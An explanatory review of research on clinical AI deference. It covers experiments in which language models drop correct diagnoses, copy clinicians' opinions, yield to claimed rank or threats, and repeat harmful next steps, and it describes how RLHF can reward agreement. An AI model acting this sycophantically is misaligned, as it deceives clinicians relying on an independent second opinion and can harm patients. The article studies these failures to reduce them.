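# Keeping clinical AI independent: how to stop decision support from simply agreeing with clinicians

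## What independence means for a clinical AI system, and why it matters

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific diagnoses, risk estimates or recommendations while they decide. *Clinical Decision Support*, an overview from ONC, the US government's health IT office, also counts computer alerts, order sets for particular conditions, reference material and diagnostic support as examples. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and answer questions in words, are a recent addition. A clinician can now paste in a case history, ask for a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings), and then discuss the list with the model.

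When a patient is puzzling or a treatment is risky, clinicians have long asked a colleague to review the case and reach their own view, because a second person will often avoid the first one's mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, describe a common hope that LLMs will catch diagnoses that clinicians miss.

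That kind of safety net depends on an independent read, meaning an assessment of the patient's data made without seeing anyone else's opinion on the case. An AI system can lose this independence just because the clinician mentions a suspected diagnosis in the question.

### Two ways of leaning on the other party

When a clinician and an AI system work on the same case, either can rely too much on the other. Automation bias is the clinician's tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

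Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the gap probably understates the effect on those who read it.

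A clinical AI system is deferring when it moves towards a clinician's opinion because the clinician stated it, without any new evidence. In research on chatbots in general, sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is correct. Lopez and colleagues add a narrower term, content steering, for cases where a clinician's diagnoses or next steps reappear in the model's supposedly independent answer, beyond what the model would have produced alone. Clinicians have little chance of recognising steered content because, unlike open agreement, it appears as an item in the model's own list with the model's own reasons attached.

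The two failures can reinforce each other. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found both in a study of 70 physicians who worked with a customised GPT-4 system. At least 96% agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own differential. If the recommendations partly echo that differential, the added confidence has no basis. The absence of an alert can have the same effect. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, describes a tendency among clinicians to treat it as active reassurance.

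A remedy for automation bias may not reduce a model's deference to clinicians. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's advice scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. Such ratings help clinicians judge a recommendation, but do not stop a clinician's opinion from influencing it. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer protects them from anchoring, the pull of the first opinion seen on a later judgement, but it can make deference worse if the software then passes their diagnosis to the model and anchors its answer.

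### Independent judgement without authority to act

Independence here means that the AI forms its own assessment, whether or not it has the authority to act on it. A radiologist giving a second opinion may disagree with the surgeon, who still decides whether to operate, and an AI system can have the same role. Conversely, software that automatically orders whatever scan the clinician's note suggests has the authority to act but no judgement of its own.

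US regulation already treats the human as the decision-maker. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which decision-support functions fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health care professional's (HCP's) decision and let that professional review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA takes this to cover software that informs a decision but is "not intended to replace or direct the HCP's judgment". One of its examples is a function that offers a differential diagnosis for the clinician to review, revise and finalise.

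These conditions do not require the software to agree with its user, or to form its view independently of the user's. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a report with a diagnostic recommendation, without analysing the image. It may save time, but it cannot give a second opinion on the findings because it has only the radiologist's account of the image.

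### What copying does to a second opinion

A small calculation gives an idea of how much is at stake. Take cases with a yes-or-no answer, for example whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung. The clinician is wrong in 20% of them. With probability *c* the AI copies the clinician's answer. Otherwise it judges independently, and is then also wrong 20% of the time. For both to be wrong, the clinician must err and the AI must either copy the error or make one of its own:

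P(both wrong) = 0.2 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2]

By the same reasoning, the clinician and the AI are both right with probability 0.8 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8]. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so the share of cases on which they agree is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong.

| Copying rate *c* | Both wrong | Clinician's errors that the AI flags | Agreed answers that are wrong | Cases with disagreement |
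|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 5.9% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 14.3% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If the AI never copies the clinician, its agreement lowers the chance that the clinician is wrong from 20% to 5.9%. If it copies in half of the cases, agreement lowers that chance only to 14.3%, and the AI flags half as many of the clinician's errors. If it always copies (*c* = 1), agreement carries no information, and a clinician who mistakes it for an independent opinion will feel about 94% sure when the evidence justifies only 80%.

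The AI's accuracy does not change with *c*. It is wrong in 20% of cases whether it copies or not, because the clinician it copies is wrong just as often. A benchmark that scores only final answers would therefore give the same score to an AI that always copies the clinician and one that judges each case independently.

Independence also creates work, because someone has to spend time on every disagreement. The last column shows that without copying, the clinician and the AI disagree on about a third of cases, and the clinician is right in half of those.

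Real second opinions will do worse than the first row of the table, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the cases are easy, with the clinician and the AI each wrong in 5% of them, and half are hard, with each wrong in 35%. Each still errs in 20% of cases overall, and neither copies the other. But both are wrong in 6.25% of cases instead of 4%, the AI flags 69% of the clinician's errors instead of 80%, and 8.6% of agreed answers are wrong. An observer who knew only how often both were wrong, and assumed that all cases were equally hard, would infer a copying rate of 14% when the true rate was zero. Counting agreements is therefore a poor way to detect deference. Detecting it requires knowing what the model would have answered without the clinician's opinion, which is why Lopez and colleagues define content steering against that baseline.

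### The case for some deference

An independent AI system can still take account of what clinicians tell it. The clinician has usually met the patient, and the record may not include how ill the patient looks, where the abdomen is tender or which part of the history changed when the patient repeated it. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases supplied information that clinicians in practice must gather by taking a history, examining the patient and choosing tests. Even an opinion given without reasons can therefore be some evidence, since it may rest on observations that the AI has not received.

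An AI can also become more accurate by copying a clinician who makes fewer errors. Suppose the clinician is wrong in 10% of cases and the AI in 20%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the clinician is right about 69% of the time. If the AI's only task were to give the most accurate answer, it should copy the clinician in every case, which would raise its accuracy from 80% to 90%. Experiments show some of this benefit. Lopez and colleagues found that expert reasoning improved the diagnoses of all 21 model configurations they tested, while misleading reasoning made most of them worse.

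But the clinician already has their own opinion. If the AI's answer includes it, the clinician counts the same judgement twice and cannot see the one thing the AI could have added. A clinician with good reason to trust the examination can still overrule an AI that reports its own reading, but cannot separate the two opinions once the AI has blended them. For a system that serves as a check, then, the argument from accuracy is a reason to give the clinician's view more weight in the final decision, not to mix it into the AI's assessment.

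A reasonable aim is for the AI to respond to evidence, not to the mere fact that someone holds an opinion. A clinician's note that "her left calf is swollen" should change the AI's assessment, but "I think this is a clot" should not. If the opinion is based on something missing from the record, the clinician can add that observation.

Current models fall short of this aim, as Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They kept each case and the clinician's proposed answer fixed and changed only the description of the clinician. The same answer generally persuaded the models more often when it came from a specialist than from a medical student. A small difference may be defensible, since specialists are probably right more often, but the physician's stated country also made a difference, which is harder to defend. Requiring reasons is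 not enough to prevent these errors, because fabricated explanations for wrong answers drew models away from correct ones, even though sound explanations corrected many of their mistakes. Models also need to check arguments against the facts of the case, though making them harder to mislead may make them harder to correct.

### Why training on human approval can reward agreement

Chat models probably defer to users partly because of how developers train them. After training a model on a large body of text, developers commonly refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that match the user's belief,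 the reward model will learn to give such answers higher scores.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the consequence mathematically. In an idealised version of the procedure, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers earn enough extra reward to double their weight relative to corrections. After training, the model agrees 46% of the time. A model that originally agreed 1% of the time would rise to only 2%. Such training therefore increases agreement with mistakes most where the model was unsure to begin with, and in medicine those are likely to be the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

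Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreeing with the user. They took questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On the rest, the reward favoured correction, and selecting answers by reward reduced sycophancy. This suggests that human feedback favours agreement often enough to matter, though not uniformly.

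Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement with a user's error because they share the mistake or simply prefer the answer that feels more supportive. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and ordinary users in their experiments rated the agreeable models as higher quality, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the model more sycophantic.

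Lopez and colleagues attribute the deference they saw in clinical cases to this kind of training, which developers optimise for consumers rather than for clinical collaboration. They did not test that explanation, and Shapira and colleagues used questions from general-knowledge benchmarks. The link to medicine is therefore a plausible inference, and measuring the size of the effect there requires experiments with clinical cases.

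## How a clinician's opinion changes the model's answer

Lopez and colleagues collected models' answers with and without a clinician's opinion for 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each record describes a difficult hospital case, the specialists' reasoning and the final diagnosis. They cut each record off before the specialists' discussion, leaving the history, examination and test results. A medical student extracted the specialists' differential and the next steps that led to the answer from the discussion, and an experienced clinician checked both.

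The researchers tested each model on every case under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's next steps and differential, which always included the correct diagnosis. In the third, misleading condition, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the differential and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They always instructed the model to analyze the case independently and, when they included a clinician's input, not to mimic the clinician.

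The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Six were tested at more than one setting for how much they reason before answering, for a total of 21 configurations. Because answers vary from run to run, each configuration answered every case 20 times per condition.

The model's differential shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs without the expert's input and in 93.5% with it. The share of runs with three or more next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The instruction not to mimic the clinician evidently did not stop the expert's input from steering the content of the answers, though the effect varied greatly between models. The share of the expert's next steps that appeared in the answer rose by 53 percentage points for GPT-4o but by only 7 for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning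 setting.

### Better reasoning or copying?

With the expert's input, all 21 configurations included the correct diagnosis in their differential more often, by 20.4 points on average. But the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list into its answer would score 100% without using any information about the patient. Lopez and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate this kind of copying from better reasoning. They also found that every configuration ranked the correct diagnosis first more often. Copying explains this less easily, since the model still had to pick one item out of several.

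The misleading input made the models include the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, and was 17.2 points for Llama 3.3. Gemini 3 Pro showed no measurable drop.

A model could show the larger gain without being able to tell good advice from bad. The misleading clinician left out the right diagnosis but never argued for a wrong one. If a model simply added all of the clinician's suggestions to its own list, it would gain whenever the expert had thought of something it had missed, and lose nothing when the clinician's list was incomplete. The misleading input could do harm only if the model dropped a correct diagnosis that it would otherwise have listed. On balance, GPT-4o did this in about three of every ten runs.

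Some of the models may have been trained on these published cases. Lopez and colleagues compared cases from before and after each model's training cutoff and found that the models did not consistently do better on the older ones. Training on a case would help a model keep the right answer, so the losses could be larger for patients whose cases were not in the training data.

### Harmful next steps

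The misleading clinician's next steps could delay the diagnosis, expose the patient to needless procedures or postpone a necessary treatment. Clinicians rated each step on a World Health Organization scale of potential harm and set aside 13 as harmless, leaving 246. The table gives the share of these steps that a model itself recommended in at least one of the 20 runs, before any of the countermeasures that Lopez and colleagues later tested.

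| Potential harm | Average of 21 configurations | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 89.8% | 91.5% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 90.2% | 82.0% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, the share fell steadily as the potential harm rose, so most models filtered the suggestions to some extent, though GPT-4o hardly filtered them.

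These percentages overstate the risk in a single consultation, because a step counted if it appeared in just one of 20 runs. They also include steps that the model might have recommended without the clinician's prompting. Compared with answers to the case alone, GPT-4o's average overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most. Much of what the table shows for Gemini may therefore not be echoing. The bottom row also rests on few examples, since its percentages imply that only about 27 steps carried a risk of death.

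### Rank, workplace and track record

The clinician in these experiments had no stated rank or reputation. Zhu and colleagues varied such details one at a time, testing GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice questions at about the level of the later parts of the US medical licensing exam. Their main measure, the persuasion rate, is how often a model that first gave a different answer switches to the clinician's.

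The seniority test added one sentence to the prompt, stating that a person of a given rank had diagnosed the case and chosen a particular answer. GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 2.0% for a medical student and 12.8% for a specialist. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.5% to 14.4%, and Qwen's only from 3.1% to 5.8%. Even a correct answer from a medical student lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 points compared with no opinion, while the same answer from a specialist raised it by 10.1 points.

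The physician's workplace had a similar but smaller effect. GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 6.6% for a physician at a prestigious academic centre and 2.8% for one at a rural hospital. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy, however, hardly changed with the institution.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a record of nine earlier cases, stating how many the physician and the model had each diagnosed correctly. GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 0.8% when the physician had been wrong every time, 5.8% when right six times, and 18.8% when always right. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose similarly when the physician's record was perfect, from 5.0% to 16.6%.

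A track record is much better evidence than a job title. The prompt describing a physician with a perfect record also said that the model had been wrong in all nine cases, so anyone who believed it would have had good reason to defer more often than these models did. But the models had no evidence beyond the claim, which anyone could type. A false claim could lead a model to accept wrong advice or to reject correct advice. When a physician described as having made nine errors gave the correct answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 14.3 points.

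### Several physicians against one

Zhu and colleagues next took the 216 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and told it that others disagreed and preferred a specific wrong answer. GPT-4o changed 1.4% of its answers when told that one physician disagreed, 22.0% when told that three physicians unanimously disagreed, and 24.1% when told that the hospital's clinical review committee disagreed. The other two models reacted in much the same way when the message gave no alternative answer. In that case, disagreement from three physicians changed 28.5% of Qwen's correct answers and 39.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's, more than disagreement from the committee did for either model. A claim that a clinical guideline supported the model's answer almost eliminated the effect in all three models.

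Whether a model should defer to three physicians who agree depends on how they reached their view. Suppose that each is right 80% of the time on a question with five options, and that their errors are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. An answer they all share is right 99.9% of the time if they chose it independently, but only 80% of the time if two of them endorsed the first one's choice. The physicians in the prompts were unanimous, but the prompts did not include whether they had judged the case separately, and a clinician reporting a team's view to a model may well leave that out too.

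### Written reasons

A written rationale was the most effective form of persuasion that Zhu and colleagues tried on GPT-4o. Telling the model it was wrong and naming another answer overturned 1.2% of its correct answers. Adding professional authority raised this to 3.8%. Adding a plausible but fabricated rationale instead raised it to 31.2%, and adding both raised it to 38.7%.

Reasons could also correct the model's mistakes. Authority alone corrected 28.3% of GPT-4o's wrong first answers, and a sound rationale corrected 93.5%. Reassuringly, reasons had more effect than rank, and sound reasons changed the model's answer about three times as often as fabricated ones. But that ratio probably overstates how well the model tells sound reasons from fabricated ones. The sound reasons were tested on the 92 questions it had got wrong, where its first answer may have been little more than a guess,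 while the fabricated ones were tested on questions it had answered correctly.

How a clinician's opinion affects the model's value as a second opinion depends on how often the clinician is wrong. In 1,000 cases like these exam questions, GPT-4o alone would be right about 70% of the time. Suppose the clinician errs in 20% of cases, independently of the model, and always gives reasons. In roughly 140 cases the clinician would be wrong and the model right, and the clinician's reasons would lead the model to a wrong answer in 44 of them. In about 239 cases the clinician would be right and the model wrong, and the reasons would correct the model in 223. The model's accuracy would rise from 70% to 88%, but it would miss almost a third of the clinician's mistakes that it would have caught alone.

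Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o itself write the fabricated rationales by telling it that a wrong option was correct and asking for a justification. A clinician's honest but mistaken argument might change its answer more or less often than these rationales did. Other models may respond differently to reasons, since Lopez and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed correct diagnoses more often after a bare assertion than after a reasoned argument.

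### Pressure over several rounds

A clinician who disagrees with a model may go on arguing. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, built a test called MED-STRESS to study this. They drew 800 questions from four medical question sets, using only questions that three strong models had all answered correctly. The model under test answers each question and then receives three messages of increasing force. The researchers wrote four scripts:

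- **Baseline:** the user repeatedly asks the model to check its answer.
- **Authority:** a senior doctor, and then the Chief of Medicine, disputes the diagnosis.
- **Logical trap:** the user insists that the patient's vital signs or physiology contradict the diagnosis, without identifying a real contradiction.
- **Safety pressure:** the user warns that the patient could die and raises the threat of malpractice.

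None of the scripts contains new clinical evidence, so abandoning a correct answer counts as a failure. The main measure is resilience, the share of initially correct answers that the model still gives after the third message.

| Model | Correct before pressure | Resilience, average of four scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 80.4% |
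| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.4% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 93.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 41.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 78.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o had the highest initial accuracy but kept fewer than half of its correct answers. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model tuned for medicine, kept almost none. An accuracy benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to which model will keep its answer.

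How often correct answers were abandoned depended as much on the script as on the model. GPT-4o abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers under the baseline script, 58.1% under safety pressure, 63.1% under the logical trap and 96.2% under authority.

The last figure seems to contradict the findings of Zhu and colleagues, who also put GPT-4o under repeated pressure from a senior physician. After GPT-4o answered correctly, they sent it the same message ten times, and the senior physician had less effect than a user who claimed no rank.

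| Study | Message to GPT-4o | Rounds | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Plain disagreement, repeated unchanged | 10 | 22.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | "Attending/chief physician" disagrees, repeated unchanged | 10 | 8.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Requests to check the answer | 3 | 16.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Senior doctor, then Chief of Medicine, with rising force | 3 | 96.2% |

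Zhu and colleagues counted a change at any point in the ten rounds, while Xiao and colleagues counted only answers that were wrong after the last message. Their results still roughly agree in the rows without a claim to authority, where the messages are alike. The results disagree when a senior physician is involved because the physician says different things in the two studies. In the ten-round experiment, the physician only states a rank and a belief that the model is wrong. In MED-STRESS, the Chief of Medicine cites 30 years of experience and suggests that the model align with the chief's judgement. In the final message, the chief orders the model to switch to a named wrong answer and threatens to report it.

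The threat cannot explain the whole collapse. Xiao and colleagues' average over the three rounds implies that GPT-4o had dropped at least about 45% of its correct answers by the second message, before the threat and the named alternative arrived. Harder questions are also an unlikely explanation, since three models had already agreed on the answers. The system prompt may have contributed, because Zhu and colleagues told the model to base its decision on the clinical evidence. The most likely explanation is that a title alone adds little to a repeated objection, while a title combined with an instruction to comply adds a lot, but neither study varied the two separately. Hospital chiefs are unlikely to threaten a model in practice, so the 96% is best treated as a worst case.

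### Pushback from ordinary users

Models can also change their answers when people who claim no expertise question them. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed each answer with four messages from an ordinary user, moving from mild confusion to open scepticism about the AI. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 yes/no/maybe research questions.

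On the diagnostic cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its first diagnosis through all four messages 94% of the time, GPT-5 83%, GPT-4o 39%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% and Claude Haiku 4.5 5%. Both Claude models changed more than half of their diagnoses after the first message, in which the user only sounded confused. On the research questions, Gemini 3 Pro was the steadiest model but kept only half of its answers, and GPT-5 kept 17%.

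Kim and colleagues count a case as changed once the model first reverses its answer, even if it later returns to the original. On the research questions, they also count a change from "yes" to "maybe". Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reversals after plain disagreement were usually brief, so the lasting damage may be smaller than these figures suggest.

Most of the models changed correct answers more readily than wrong ones. On the research questions, GPT-5 changed 88% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as miscalibrated confidence, but part of the reason may be hedging, because they also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to answer "maybe" and keep that answer. If most of those "maybe" answers were wrong, they would count as wrong answers that the models kept. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1, which had the lowest initial accuracy at 40%,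 kept its wrong answers about five times as often as its correct ones, the highest ratio among OpenAI's models.

Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was asked to choose between its own earlier wrong answer and a physician's correct one, it chose its own about 70% of the time, whichever came first in the prompt. A model that gives up correct answers too easily can therefore still reject a clinician's corrections.

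### Before or after the model has answered

Lopez and colleagues supplied the clinician's view with the case, while MED-STRESS and the experiment by Kim and colleagues challenged the model after it had answered. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared the two timings directly, using 500 consumer-health questions and a false claim written for each. It also varied the user's stated role, the evidence the user cited and whether the prompt already contained the correct answer. The 48 combinations, each run ten times per question on five models, produced 1.2 million trials. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, all open-weight models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

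When the false claim came with the question, the models endorsed it in 2.5% of trials. When the user raised it after a correct answer, they switched to it in 7.0%. This switch rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS to 14.1% for the DeepSeek model. Putting the correct answer in the prompt lowered the average switch rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

Claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds of success after a correct answer by 2.6 compared with a layperson, and claiming to be a medical student multiplied them by 2.2. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, however, students had almost no influence. The two studies used different models and also gave the student a different part in the conversation. Ping and colleagues had the student address the model directly and assert a medical claim, while Zhu and colleagues only told the model which answer a student had selected. The influence of a given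 rank evidently differs between set-ups.

Results on whether supporting evidence makes a false claim more persuasive also seem to conflict. Ping and colleagues found that invented sources made the claim more persuasive when it came with the question, but less persuasive after the model had answered, when its success rate fell from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several. The written reasoning of two of the models also contained more assessment of the user's claim when it came after an answer. Yet fabricated rationales overturned many of GPT-4o's correct answers at that same stage. The difference may be that a citation to a non-existent article gives the model a reason to doubt the claim, while an argument built from the patient's own findings has no such obvious flaw.

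The choice of questions had a larger effect than the choice of model. False claims about how common a disease is or who is at risk succeeded in 16.6% of trials, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics such as symptoms and treatment. So two studies can report quite different rates for the same model just because they ask about different topics.

### Newer models and medical images

Many of the most striking figures above come from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus are much more recent, and both still deferred to rank and to groups. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026. They wrote 200 dental radiology cases, half with an image, and asked for free-text diagnoses rather than multiple-choice answers.

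The models were right in 58.8% of cases on average when the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt included a specialist's opinion that the finding was consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to 35.5%. The odds of a model adopting the wrong diagnosis were almost three times as high when it was attributed to a specialist as when it was suggested without attribution. Overall, results were similar for image and text cases.

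Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 65.0%, the highest of the five models, to 32.5%. Gemini models had been among the steadiest in the tests by Lopez and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The difference may be partly because Geduk and colleagues left the optional reasoning modes off and wrote their prompts in Turkish. They also gave the models a specific, plausible wrong diagnosis at the outset, which neither of the other tests did. A hospital cannot assume that a model that scores well on one of these tests will do well on the others.

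### From scripts to real clinicians

Researchers or language models wrote nearly all of the opinions in these experiments. To test whether real opinions have the same effect, Lopez and colleagues used 92 assessments that 28 clinicians had entered during the trial by Everett and colleagues. They tested only GPT-4o, on unpublished cases. The share of runs with three or more shared diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%, and the share with three or more shared next steps rose from 12.6% to 75.2%. So steering does not depend on tidy, researcher-written input, at least in GPT-4o. In 25 of the 92 assessments, the clinician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it, so misleading input is not rare in difficult cases.

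Exam questions also differ from practice in that they supply every relevant fact and have a single accepted answer, so a model that changes a correct answer without new evidence has clearly made a mistake. On a ward, the clinician may disagree because of something missing from the record, and deferring may then be sensible. The experiments measure how easily an unsupported opinion changes a model's answer, but not how often deference harms patients, which also depends on how often clinicians are wrong and how often they share their opinion with the model.

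In MED-STRESS and the ten-round experiment, the scripted clinician also keeps objecting however well the model defends its answer, whereas a real clinician might accept the defence. Because no clinician took part in the conversations, none of these experiments could measure whether a steered answer led to different treatment.

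## Who gives an opinion first, and what the AI is allowed to see

A hospital usually cannot retrain a model, but it can decide when the clinician and the AI give their opinions and what each has seen by then. In a randomised trial, Everett and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to receive the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. In a one-hour session, each physician worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written them.

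The AI was GPT-4 with a long custom prompt. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system at the start and could use its analysis while writing their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept what they had written.

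In both groups, the system could then combine the two opinions in a table, with a short critique. The table showed whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed each candidate diagnosis. After that, physicians could discuss the case with the AI before submitting their final answers.

Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when the AI went first. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers, since no separate group worked without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 points in favour of it going first. Physicians working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, whose accuracy Everett and colleagues give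 as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results, based on 30 of its answers.

The order made more difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. In the AI-second group, scores for these decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.) The gains were also larger than the losses, with 29 of the 52 gains being at least two points out of a possible four, while 11 of the 12 losses were a single point.

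The AI-first advantage has at least two possible explanations. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first may have anchored on it, which would raise their scores because this AI was better at the cases than they were. With a weaker AI, the same anchoring would lower their scores. Alternatively, the AI may have given the AI-second group worse advice because it had already seen their answers.

### Why telling the model to ignore an opinion is not enough

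Everett and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a prompt that told the model to review the case and conduct its "independent analysis" before considering the physician's input. During the trial, the facilitator noticed transcripts in which the model seemed not to follow this instruction, so the researchers later checked 58 encounters, 29 chosen at random from each group, covering two of the six cases. GPT-4o judged whether each of a physician's diagnoses and next steps appeared in the AI's analysis, in the same or equivalent words.

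Some overlap would occur even if the model ignored the physician, because both were working on the same patient. The researchers estimated this overlap by comparing the model's analyses in the AI-first group, where it had seen only the case, with the initial answers of physicians in the AI-second group.

| What appeared in the AI's analysis | AI had seen only the case | AI had also seen the physician's answers |
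|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The first row amounts to 1 of 29 encounters against 14 of 29. Two cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But the gap is large, and Lopez and colleagues found a similar one when they gave GPT-4o 92 of the trial's physician assessments.

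The instruction probably failed because a language model generates each word from all the text it has received, so the physician's diagnoses could influence the "independent" analysis from its first word. Telling the model to do its own analysis first changes the order in which it writes, but the diagnoses are still in its input.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared telling models to ignore information with actually withholding it, though outside medicine. They wrote 60 disputes, such as flatmates disagreeing about cleaning, and gave the models both sides' accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both tended to favour the user's side.

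Both models still showed a significant bias when told to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if they did not know. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. In a clinic, a model that disagreed with clinicians because they were clinicians would not be independent either.

In a second experiment, the models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the same model made when the prompt omitted the person's race and gender. They measured the gap in log-odds, where a gap of zero means that including race and gender made no difference.

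| What GPT-4.1 received | Average gap from its answer without the information |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation, with an instruction to consider only that | 7.25 |

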